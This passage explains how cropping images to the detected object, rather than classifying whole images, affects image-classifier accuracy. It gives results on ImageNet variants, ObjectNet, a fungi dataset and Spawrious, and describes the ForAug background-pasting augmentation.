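On ordinary ImageNet photographs, cropping barely reduced accuracy, perhaps because a box still includes some background and the crop enlarges the object. Accuracy fell on Hard ImageNet partly because the crops were poor. When Janouskova and colleagues used the true label to guide the detector, the combined method was more accurate than classifying the whole image. On ObjectNet, a simple central crop produced most of the gain, so finding the object mattered much less there than on ImageNet-A.

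Background is more clearly useful for identifying mushrooms, because many species grow only in certain surroundings. On a dataset of fungi, a ConvNeXt trained on crops scored 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for one trained on whole images. The accuracy of BioCLIP, a vision-language model for biology, fell from 18.6% with whole images to 13.6% with crops. The detector's boxes were cruder on fungi, which may explain part of both drops.

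Training images can also keep some of an object's usual context. *ForAug* (2025) pastes each object onto its own background with the gap filled in, or onto one from the same class or any class. Only the last option breaks the link between object and scene. The method also mixes in unaltered photographs, so a user can control how often objects appear in their usual surroundings during training.

Combining a crop with the whole image works less well when the classifier has learned a strong shortcut. On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole images and 94.3% when trained and tested on crops, but 83.0% with the two combined. The whole-image network often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and these outweighed correct answers from the crop.
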